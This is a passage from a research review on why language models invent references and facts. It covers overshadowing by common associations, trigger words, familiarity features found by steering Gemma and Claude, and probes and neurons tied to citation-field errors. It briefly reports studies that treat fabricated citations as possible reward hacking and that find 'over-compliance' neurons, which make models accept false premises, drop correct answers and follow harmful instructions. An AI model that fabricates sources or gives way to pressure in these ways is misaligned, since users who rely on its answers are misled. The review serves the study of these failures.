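Among the 68 partly correct references, titles and first authors were more often right for highly cited papers. Co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable. Niimi suggests that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, but rarely give page numbers outside bibliographies. The result for titles partly reflects the method, because Niimi mainly used the title to decide whether a reference matched a real paper.

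The year had no relationship with citation count. Niimi attributes this to the model picking a year when the topic was active instead of recalling the paper's own date. A simpler explanation is that the model may have taken the year from the prompt, not from its training data, since the prompt specified "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four of Niimi's examples of errors on highly cited papers, the model gave the year as 2023, when the real dates were 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022.

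The prompt also told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but the model still filled in wrong volumes and pages. It had no option to list fewer than five papers.

One of the four examples, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", seems to recombine parts of real references. Its authors and journal come from a 2020 article by Ian Goodfellow and others, and its main title comes from a 2014 paper by the same group. Niimi describes the subtitle only as typical of a survey, but it also appears in a well-known 2013 survey, "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives". Yoshua Bengio is the first author of that survey and the last author listed in the false reference, so a shared author could have linked the three records. However, the phrase is ordinary enough that a model could produce it without the survey, and nobody outside OpenAI can remove the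 survey from GPT-4.1's training data to test this.

### Common associations that displace rare ones

A model that hasn't learned a rare fact well may substitute a common fact with similar wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* gives the example of a DeepSeek model that was asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws, but the right answer was Yi Tay. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for this kind of error.

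Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect by training models on data with known proportions. In one dataset, for every five invented events that took place in Dubai, one took place in Istanbul. All the questions had the same form, and only the description of the event differed. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" for the event in Istanbul. To allow for models that haven't learned the common answer either, the researchers used a relative rate:

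$$R=\frac{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{question about the rare case})}{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{question about a common case})}$$

The researchers trained models from scratch on meaningless sequences of tokens, with ratios of common to rare examples from 2:1 to 100:1. *R* rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 increased it by as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. *R* also rose when the words that identified the rare case made up a smaller part of the question. They then used these results to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and the predictions were off by an average of 8.0 per cent of the actual rate.

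This is stronger evidence than a text search, because the researchers changed the training data and the errors changed with it. It also shows that a fact's rarity relative to competing facts matters, not just how often it appears. The researchers found more overshadowing in larger models, but this may not apply to commercial models, because they trained models with up to 13 billion weights on only about 20 million tokens.

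Overshadowing may also help explain why models tend to credit fabricated references to prolific researchers, if the leading names in a wide field displace the few specialists on a narrow topic.

### Words that trigger a false answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a way to find which words in a request lead to a particular false answer. The words must be in order but needn't be next to each other. For a group of words *w* and a false answer *a*, the strength of the association is

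$$\Psi(a,w)=\log\frac{P(a\text{ in the output}\mid w\text{ in the input})}{P(a\text{ in the output})}$$

If a false title normally appears in 1 per cent of replies but in 60 per cent of replies to requests containing certain words, *Ψ* is log 60, or about 4.1. When the word groups occur independently, the strengths of their associations add up, so several weak ones can together outweigh the right answer. In one example, an OLMo model was completing a description of a singer born in New York whose name began with "El". Adding a sentence about *The Lion King* made the model more likely to answer Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but wasn't born in New York.

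To find the trigger, the software creates 512 variants of the request by randomly replacing words with similar ones. It scores each token by how strongly it is linked to the false answer, then builds longer groups one token at a time, keeping the best 20 each time. Finally, the researchers put the chosen words into new text, some of it random, and check whether the model gives the same false answer.

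| | Llama, 70 billion weights | OLMo, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, this method | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| All tasks, best existing method | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| False references, this method | 30.1% | 48.4% |
| False references, best existing method | 14.7% | 27.4% |

In one test, GPT-4o had to summarise a paper from its arXiv address, without web access. It instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous 2014 paper with a different address. Part of the address, including the digits for the year and month, triggered this answer. When Sun and colleagues surrounded similar addresses with nonsense or a story about a cat, the model still named the Adam paper. The model filled the gap with a real paper, so checking only that the paper exists would not reveal the error.

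Sun and colleagues then searched the training text of the OLMo model. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the answer. They concluded that the associations come from the training text.

That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't account for how common each answer is. "Yes" and small numbers, for example, appear in many documents whatever the trigger, and models often produce them. The tasks included yes-or-no questions and questions with numerical answers, so common answers could explain part of the correlation. Sun and colleagues also didn't remove the documents and retrain the model.

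Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests why models learn rare facts less well. The training signal for an association is limited by the frequency of its words multiplied by the gap between the model's prediction and the true frequency. If a researcher's surname and a general topic occur together a thousand times as often as a specialist's surname and a narrow topic, the rare association may receive only a thousandth of the correction for an equally large error.

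### When nothing is strongly associated

For some missing facts, no single guess is much more likely than the others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Sun and colleagues attribute such cases to chance in choosing the next token, because no words in the request are strongly linked to any answer.

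Researchers can repeat a request with different surrounding words to test whether a false answer is linked to particular words in the request. If the same wrong name keeps returning, they can look for the words that trigger it.

Words that occur together in training documents can't explain every false answer. Even the triggers that Sun and colleagues found failed to reproduce the answer more than half the time, and the historical figures in *HALoGEN*'s invented meetings rarely appeared in the same document. The removal test by Sindlinger and colleagues suggests that a model can sometimes give a true answer even when no training document states it directly.

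Zucchet and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic biographies were overconfident about people they hadn't seen in training. This is a clearer case, because no document could have linked those people's full names to the answers. The models had probably learned that a name should lead to a specific birthplace or employer, and applied this to new names. The statistical bound doesn't require such confidence, since a calibrated model would spread its probability over all plausible answers.

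## How a model judges whether it knows a name

Researchers have found internal signals in several models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Changing these signals made one model refuse to say where LeBron James was born and invent a birthday for a player who doesn't exist.

### How a model recalls a fact

These models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's internal state, and every layer adds to it. In each layer, several units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The rest of the layer processes each token's state separately.

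Suppose the text is "LeBron James joined the" and the model should continue with "Lakers". The token "James" could belong to thousands of people, so attention in the early layers brings "LeBron" into the state at "James", the last token of the name. The next layers add information associated with the full name, such as basketball and his teams. In later layers, attention heads copy the attribute that fits "joined the" to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token.

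Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models by activation patching. They ran a model on one sentence about a known player and another about an unknown one, copied part of the internal state from the first run into the second, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first answer. If copying the state at the last token of the name makes the model predict "Lakers", the known player's team, that state must carry information about the team. They also looked at what individual attention heads in later layers extract. One head produces "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "Reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

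When the name is unknown, the same heads have little to extract. The model can still produce a plausible team from the wording of the question and whatever the parts of the name suggest.

### Finding directions for known and unknown names

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's internal state *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

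$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j\,d_j$$

Each *d_j* is a direction, a fixed pattern across the numbers in the state, and *a_j* is its activity. The term *b* is the same for every state. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the number of active directions, so nearly all the *a_j* are zero at any moment. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise.

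To find features for familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the names in between. Then they scored each feature by how often it was active at the last token of a name:

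$$s_j=(\text{share of known names with }a_j>0)-(\text{share of unknown names with }a_j>0)$$

They scored features for unknown names with the sign reversed. To find features that work for names in general, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories. A feature that scored 0.7 for players but had its lowest score, 0.3, for cities would be ranked at 0.3.

The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second feature also tended to be active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Those songs are real, so the feature doesn't simply detect made-up names.

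It is less clear whether these features track knowledge or fame. Models usually get more facts right about famous people, so a feature that responded only to how common a name is would also score well.

### Steering a model to refuse or invent

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the internal state:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha\,d_j$$

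Ferrando and colleagues steered the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 while it answered 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, but adding the known-name direction reduced them only slightly.

With the unknown-name direction added, for example, the model wouldn't say where LeBron James was born. It normally declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. But when the known-name direction was added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

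Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, before post-training. The directions' effect on the chat model suggests that post-training connected refusals to a familiarity signal that was already there. Such a signal could help the base model predict text, since what follows a famous name is more predictable than what follows an obscure one.

The directions also affect recall itself. The late heads that extract facts pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduces this attention even for a known name, while adding the known-name direction increases it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each direction with ten random features in three models:

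| Model | Random features beaten by the known-name direction | Random features beaten by the unknown-name direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The second-best unknown-name feature in the larger Gemma model beat nine of the ten, so the weak result may be specific to the chosen feature. In Llama, adding the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals. Across these models, the evidence is therefore stronger that a signal of unfamiliarity triggers refusal than that a signal of familiarity prevents it.

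The steering was also very strong. In the refusal tests, which used strengths between 400 and 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the internal state it changed. Even within that range, steering sometimes produced an invention. Without steering, the model said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it didn't know, was born in Berlin. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his name to Leo Barnhart.

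The familiarity signal has little effect on what the model says about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering the signal changed this only a little.

### The default refusal in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how signals like these lead to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which works roughly like this:

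1. Researchers train a more interpretable substitute for the parts of the model that process each token separately. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute had 30 million features.
2. They run it on a prompt, keep the original model's attention patterns, and add correction terms wherever the substitute differs from the original.
3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the probability of the output.
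4. They remove weak connections and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. They change the activity of these groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the model with an invented name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", not formatted as a conversation, it continued with "pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, the reply was an apology and a statement that it couldn't find a record of him.

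The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it to apologise. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so the model refuses by default. A group of "unknown name" features adds to that activation, and these also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

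The model has features specific to Michael Jordan, which activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. Both the Jordan features and this group suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model can answer "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues then set each group to a multiple of its usual activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for the first token of the reply:

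| Name | Group changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | Known answer, +5× | Chess 51%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer, −10× | Chess 39% |
| Batkin | Unknown name, −20× | Chess 88% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer, −20× | 91% for the start of words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Can't answer, +20× | Refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
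| Jordan | Unknown name, +20× | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the graph, but the last doesn't. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, whereas the unknown-name direction in Gemma made that model refuse almost everything. Perhaps the Jordan features suppress the refusal strongly enough on their own, or the two methods picked out signals with different roles. Strengthening the familiarity signal worked much better in Claude than in Gemma, although Claude's results come from a handful of prompts and Gemma's from hundreds.

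### A real paper with the wrong author

The same circuit can fail without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That is one of the most famous papers in the field, but Karpathy didn't write it. The full reply mixes correct and false statements:

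| Part of the reply | Correct? |
|---|---|
| The paper's title, and its nickname, the AlexNet paper | Yes |
| Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton as authors | Yes, but it leaves out Ilya Sutskever |
| Karpathy as their co-author | No |
| A later remark that Krizhevsky and Hinton were the main authors | Yes |
| "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions" (2015) as a paper Karpathy co-wrote | Yes |

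The only serious error is the link between Karpathy and the first paper.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper. None of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers turned these features up to five times their usual strength, the model said that Batson had written several papers but still didn't name one. At 15 times, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work about ethical decision-making in business.

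This turned a real researcher into an invented person, since no one has shown that a business author of that description exists. Titles often have an author's surname before "Principle", so pattern completion is a good explanation for this one. The subject could have come from the psychologist Daniel Batson's well-known work on altruism, but no one has tested this.

In the Karpathy case, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active. When the researchers set them to minus ten times their usual activity, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became much more active and the model apologised instead of naming a paper. The intervention removed the correct paper along with the false one. The model still associated Karpathy with deep learning, saying that he had written many influential papers in the field.

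Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly guessed that it could name one of his papers. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, such errors occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't fit this example well, because the model went on to name a paper that Karpathy did write. The model may instead have had the right answer available but at first given a more famous paper, as in the knowledge overshadowing that Zhang, Li and colleagues measured.

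The activity levels also suggest that the "known answer" features don't by themselves determine whether the model answers. For Batkin, whom the model declined to discuss, they reached 28 per cent of their level for Jordan, but for Karpathy they reached at most 16 per cent. If the two sets of measurements use the same scale, something else must have prevented a refusal for Karpathy. The "unknown name" features differed much more, at 100 per cent for Batkin and no more than 16 per cent for Karpathy. Features specific to Karpathy may have suppressed the "unknown name" features directly.

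### How much of the mechanism is visible

These features are never negative on their own, so setting one to minus ten times its usual activity puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Lindsey and colleagues take the need for such strong changes as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. More generally, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

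Attribution graphs also take the attention patterns as given. In Gemma, the familiarity directions work partly by changing how much late heads attend to a name. If Claude has a similar mechanism, these graphs can't show it.

The basic finding holds up across different methods and models. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude similar to those Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma, and Ferrando's team reproduced much of its work in Llama. But all these models date from 2024. Neither study tested later versions of Claude, which may have a different circuit, and Lindsey and colleagues expect more advanced models to have more sophisticated ways of assessing what they know.

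Other features may carry information about the answer, not just the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for these in an earlier Gemma chat model, using only questions that it had answered. One feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, comparing the feature's activity would identify the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "under investigation". Such a signal could be useful for a name like Karpathy's, which the model recognises but can't always connect to the right paper.

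*HalluSAE* (2026) links sparse-autoencoder features to particular types of error, including shifted numbers and confusion between entities. Entity confusion fits the Karpathy case better than unfamiliarity does. However, a feature can help detect an error without causing it, and the paper presents changing these features as a promising direction for reducing hallucinations. Other researchers have looked for neurons tied specifically to citation errors.

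### Why chess?

For a request *x* and a particular false answer *a*, the probability has two factors:

$$P(a\mid x)=P(\text{the model answers}\mid x)\times P(a\mid x,\ \text{the model answers})$$

The circuit mainly accounts for the first factor. It explains why the model named a sport for Michael Batkin after researchers weakened the refusal, but not why the sport was chess.

Chess was already the most likely sport before any intervention, at 0.01 per cent. If an intervention only removes the refusal, it should raise every sport's probability by the same proportion. Two of them come close to this:

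| Intervention on the Batkin prompt | Chess | Hockey | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen "known answer" | 51% | 9% | 5.7 |
| Suppress "can't answer" | 39% | 7% | 5.6 |
| Suppress "unknown name" | 88% | 2% | 44 |

The first two ratios are almost the same, so the preference for chess over hockey seems to come from outside those two groups. Suppressing the "unknown name" features also changed the choice of sport. Those features may influence the answer, or the very strong intervention may have disturbed other parts of the model.

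Chess was the top answer after three different interventions, so the choice isn't random in the usual sense, though Lindsey and colleagues describe it as seemingly random. Chess could be a learned default for questions about sport, or the model could associate it with the surname. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the experiment with hundreds of invented names, both in Claude and in the same model before post-training. The preference for chess may also depend on the conversation format, since Claude gave pickleball for Batkin in plain text.

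Lindsey and colleagues explain the title that the model wrongly credited to Karpathy as a reasonable guess based on his field, but thousands of other deep-learning papers would also fit. To explain why the model chose this one, researchers would need to know how strongly the training text connects Karpathy with its title, and they can't search Claude's training data. His own papers probably cite the paper, so many documents may contain both his name and the title without saying that he wrote it.

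All these experiments also start with a name in the user's question. A user who asks for an expert on tide gauges gives the model a topic but no name. The topic might be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model would then begin to write a name such as Miriam Oakhurst. The "unknown name" features could respond only after the model had written part of the name, when it would have to abandon its sentence. Researchers could test this by asking for experts on obscure subjects and recording these features at every token, before and just after the model writes a name.

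## How author, title and venue errors arise inside the model

The features that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names help determine whether a model answers at all. If it does write a reference, it has to fill in several fields, and it can get some right and others wrong. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get each field wrong and looked for neurons that contribute to the errors.

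### Accuracy field by field

Chen and colleagues asked nine open models for references on 50 computing topics, in eight citation styles and in lists of 5, 10 or 15. This produced about 12,000 references per model, or 108,000 in all. The models had no web access and had to fill in five fields for each reference. Software compared the fields with the OpenAlex database, and GPT-5.4-mini then searched the web for references that didn't fully match. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93 per cent of them.

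These are the shares of correct fields for six of the models when the list had 15 references:

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 13.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 53.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, before post-training | 10.3% | 32.5% | 34.0% | 26.6% | 17.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, after post-training | 9.1% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 25.9% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
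| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 8.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 7.1% | 29.1% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 3.4% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% |

Authors were the least accurate field in all nine models, whatever the length of the list. This may be partly because a reference usually has several of them. If a model gets each of four names right 60 per cent of the time, independently, it will get the whole list right only 13 per cent of the time. The matching rule matters too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested three newer models with web search. They counted 90.7 per cent of author fields as correct when only the first author's surname had to match, but 79.6 per cent when all the surnames did. (Their prompts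 already named the first author, so neither figure measures unaided recall.)

The larger Qwen2.5 model got more DOIs right than titles, which is odd. The checking procedure may be partly responsible, because the software used the DOI, if there was one, to find the record for comparison. If a model attaches another paper's working DOI to a real title, the software finds the other paper, so the DOI could count as correct and the title as wrong.

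Errors rose sharply at the third reference in a list and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that models use up their most reliable memories first, which would make sense if a typical list opens with one or two famous papers.

Citation style made no significant difference, and neither field accuracy nor the share of fully correct references changed much between the two Qwen3 models. By contrast, Naboulsi (2026) found in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that post-training raised fabrication from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. Naboulsi's models could cite different numbers of sources, and the post-trained ones cited more, whereas Chen and colleagues required a fixed number of references from every model. Post-training may therefore affect how readily a model supplies references more than how well it recalls them.

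### Detecting errors from internal states

To look for internal signs of these errors, Chen and colleagues used the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, which has 64 layers. They put markers around each field of a finished reference, ran the text through the model again and recorded its internal state *h* at every token. For each field and layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state:

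$$P(\text{field is wrong})=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

The probe learns *w* and *b*, and *σ* converts the sum into a probability. The researchers trained the probes on 80 per cent of the topics and tested them on the rest, with equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong example a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three wrong titles score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The wrong title has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

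Chen and colleagues tested each probe on the citation field it was trained on and found AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. When they applied a probe to a different field, the AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.59, which is close to guessing. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

They also asked whether an error is already determined before the model writes anything. These probes can't show that, because they read the model's states at the field's own tokens, which are already in the text by then.

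### Failed recall or unfamiliar words?

The probes did surprisingly well in the earliest layers, where the model's state mostly reflects the token itself and the words just before it. The authors probe's lowest AUC was 0.892, in layer 8, while the year probe's AUC peaked at 0.830 in layer 2 and then fell. In the Gemma models that Ferrando and colleagues studied, facts about a name appeared in later layers.

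A probe could therefore score well by learning which words tend to appear in wrong fields. If the model writes "2023" whenever it doesn't have a date, as GPT-4.1 may have done in Niimi's examples, "2023" is a sign of an error. Separating the topics doesn't rule this out, because some of them overlap. The list includes both "Robustness and adversarial machine learning" and "Vision robustness and adversarial attacks", and the same famous papers probably appear under both, so a probe could learn their authors' names from one topic and use them in the other.

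The later layers provide better evidence of recall. The author probe improved to 0.935 by layer 46, and the title probe peaked at 0.888 in the last layer. But the author probe's gain is small compared with its score at layer 8.

A classifier trained only on the text of the fields would show how much the words explain. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls such a classifier's score a wording-only floor and finds it close to chance for most of the datasets used in a well-known study of true and false statements. The floor is much higher for some hallucination tests. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) reached an AUC of 0.98 on one popular test just by comparing the wording of the answers. That test puts the correct and the false answer in the same prompt, a flaw absent from the citation data. But Chen and colleagues report no text-only classifier, so we don't know the floor for citations.

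Without that comparison, we also can't tell whether the probe's failure to transfer between fields means the model lacks a common signal for failed recall. A probe that had learned which years are suspicious would score near chance on authors even if the model had such a signal, because what it learned about years would be useless for surnames.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide some evidence that internal states reflect recall but not truth. They blocked information from passing from a person's name to the model's answer and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. In a Llama model, false answers that depended little on the name, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of someone the model knows nothing about, were easy to detect, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. False answers that depended heavily on the name were much harder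 to detect, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.69. "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace is one of these, because the model has a real association between Obama and the city.

The citation probes' scores are closer to the first range. If they work the same way, they mainly detect fields that the model filled in with little information, and would probably miss errors such as Claude crediting a famous deep-learning paper to Andrej Karpathy, where a strong association may have produced the wrong answer.

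### Could the fields share a signal?

Probes can transfer poorly even when a shared signal exists. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements almost completely failed to detect cases where a model changed its answer to please the user. Yet a single probe trained on all the types of statement did well on each. The separate probes had relied on signals specific to their own data, although a more general one was available. Researchers could test for a shared signal in citations by training one probe on all five fields.

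Two other results suggest some sharing. Transfer between fields was noticeably higher when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral Small. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect fabricated names, dates and citations, and these probes could also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems.

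### Selecting the neurons

A probe uses the whole internal state, so it doesn't show which neurons matter. To find them, Chen and colleagues first measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, using a measure called CETT:

$$\text{CETT}_n=\frac{|a_n|\,\lVert w_n\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here *aₙ* is the neuron's activity, *wₙ* is the vector of weights through which it adds to the output, and *y* is the combined output of the layer's neurons. If the activity is 2, the weight vector has length 0.5 and the output has length 20, the contribution is 0.05. The measure ignores direction, so two neurons that push the output in opposite directions can have the same score.

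They averaged these scores over each field's tokens, which gave 1,769,472 numbers per field. They then trained a classifier to predict errors from them, adding a penalty for large weights *w* to its prediction error:

$$\alpha\left(0.8\,\lVert w\rVert_1+0.1\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2\right)$$

The first term adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so only a few neurons remain. The second adds up their squares, which makes the classifier more likely to keep neurons with similar activity together instead of choosing one arbitrarily. *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

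Because the result of a single fit can depend on the sample, they used stability selection, repeating the fit on 20 random halves of the data and keeping the neurons selected more than 60 per cent of the time. Of these, they kept only the neurons whose larger contributions predicted errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels for right and wrong, no neuron passed the test, so the selected neurons have a real statistical link to errors. However, that link could arise because the neurons respond to unfamiliar words, which may themselves be associated with errors.

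### Changing the neurons

Chen and colleagues next multiplied the activity of each group while the model wrote new references. The table shows the accuracy of the field that each group came from:

| Field | Unchanged | Amplified fourfold | Halved | Silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 76.5% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 24.2% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
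| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 44.3% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 41.1% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

The collapse in title accuracy is too large to be chance, but it may not be specific to titles. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4 per cent. A false title could explain this, since it has no correct authors or DOI, but so could general damage to the model. Nearly all the output still had the required format, which rules out only the most obvious kind of damage. Amplifying randomly chosen neurons would be a better check, but the control experiment only involved silencing them.

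The evidence that silencing reduces errors is weak. Each condition produced about 100 references (two citation styles, ten topics and five references per request), so the rise from 76.3 to 82.8 per cent represents six or seven titles. If we treat the references as independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Compared with the unchanged model, silencing improved accuracy for titles and authors, made almost no difference for DOIs, and lowered accuracy for years and venues, for an average gain of about one percentage point.

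Chen and colleagues get a larger effect by comparing their neurons with random ones. For titles, the difference is 22.9 points, but 16.4 of those points come from the harm done by silencing random neurons. That is a surprising amount of harm from silencing so few neurons, chosen at random from almost 1.8 million. Until someone explains it, comparing with the unchanged model seems safer.

The significance tests use the five fields as the sample. The smallest possible one-sided result is therefore 1/2⁵, or *p* = 0.031, when all five change in the same direction. This is the result reported for amplification. Silencing did better than the random control for every field except venue, which gives *p* = 0.062. With so few fields, the test provides little evidence either way, and the fields aren't independent because they come from the same references.

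Results for the other fields also cast doubt on the idea that each group of neurons causes one kind of error. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold made DOIs worse, as expected, but improved all four other fields. Venue accuracy rose from 41.2 to 52.6 per cent, and author accuracy reached 23.7 per cent, the same as with the authors neurons silenced. Silencing the title neurons improved years more than silencing the year neurons did. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but so may the similar gains in the table.

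### Neurons for hallucination in general

Chen and colleagues adapted their approach from *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which looked for neurons linked to false answers of any kind. Gao and colleagues asked six models general-knowledge questions, ten times each, and kept those that a model always got right or always got wrong. A sparse classifier then selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

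These neurons also helped detect answers about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For the largest Llama model, a classifier based on them was right on 96.7 per cent of such questions, compared with 69.6 per cent for one based on randomly chosen neurons. For the smallest Llama model, it was right on only 43.1 per cent, worse than guessing.

Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore describe them as neurons for over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when it is false or unsafe. This tendency could affect references, because a request for an author and a venue pushes the model to supply both.

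They trace the neurons to pretraining because classifiers trained on the finished models also detected errors in the corresponding base models, and because post-training had changed these neurons less than others in most models. This evidence concerns the stage of training and doesn't identify particular documents. It also has the same weakness as the citation probes. Questions that a model always gets wrong tend to be about obscure things, so neurons that respond to obscure words would predict errors in the base model too.

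In later tests, the signal was less general than the name suggests. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers in six domains and got an average AUC of 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 across domains. However, their domains included moral judgement and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer isn't an invented fact. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used only sets of factual questions, and their classifiers transferred much better. One trained on general trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions.

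Cavus and colleagues also found that the particular neurons matter less than the signal they carry. Of the 22 neurons they selected in a Gemma model, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method had left out, and none was selected for all three question sets. Different groups of neurons can carry much the same information, so separate lists for titles and venues don't have to mean separate mechanisms. When the researchers silenced the neurons, accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. They take this as confirmation that the neurons affect the answers, but silencing neurons that cause false answers should have raised accuracy.

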